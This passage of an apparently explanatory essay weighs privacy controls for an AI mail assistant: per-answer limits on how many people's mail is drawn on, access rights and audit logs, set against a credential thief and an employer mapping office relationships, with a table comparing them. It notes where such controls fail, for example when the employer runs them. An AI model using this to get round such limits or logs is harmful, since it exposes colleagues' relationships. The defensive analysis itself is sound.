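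Limits on bulk reading work best against maps of who gets on with whom across the office, because a map needs mail from nearly everyone, whereas the answer about Ben came from one mailbox. If no answer could draw on more than ten people's mail, the assistant could still help Ana but couldn't draw the map. The limit has to be on the number of people covered, not the number of questions, because one question can cover the whole office. It wouldn't stop the thief in Ana's account, and it would block the security analyst, who would need an exemption. Surapani and colleagues mention query limits among several unsettled ideas for controlling combined information.

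Logs don't block disclosures, but they let an auditor review a whole series of questions together afterwards. They should deter a curious colleague or manager, whose name would be on the record, much more than a thief using a stolen password. If the log includes the assistant's answers, it also becomes a collection of statements about who is close to whom, so it is safer to record only who asked, when, and whose records the assistant read.

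| Control | Thief in Ana's account asks who approves payments | Employer asks for a map of the office | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Little help, since Ana's own mail is enough | Works only if someone other than the employer sets them | Some answers disappear |
| Limit on how many people's mail an answer uses | No help | Works only if the employer can't lift it | Low, with exemptions for security staff |
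| Logs | May reveal the theft later | Works only if someone independent reads them | Very low |

A rule about outputs is hard to enforce against an employer, which usually runs the mail system, sets the access rights and keeps the logs. The AI company could impose a limit that its customers can't change, or the law could require someone else, such as a data protection officer, to read the logs. None of these controls would stop a thief who copies the mail and uses a private model.

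Surapani and colleagues want anyone who delegates a task to an agent to be able to see what it did and contest the result. Under their proposal, Ana could do this with her assistant, but Ben, who delegated nothing, could not.
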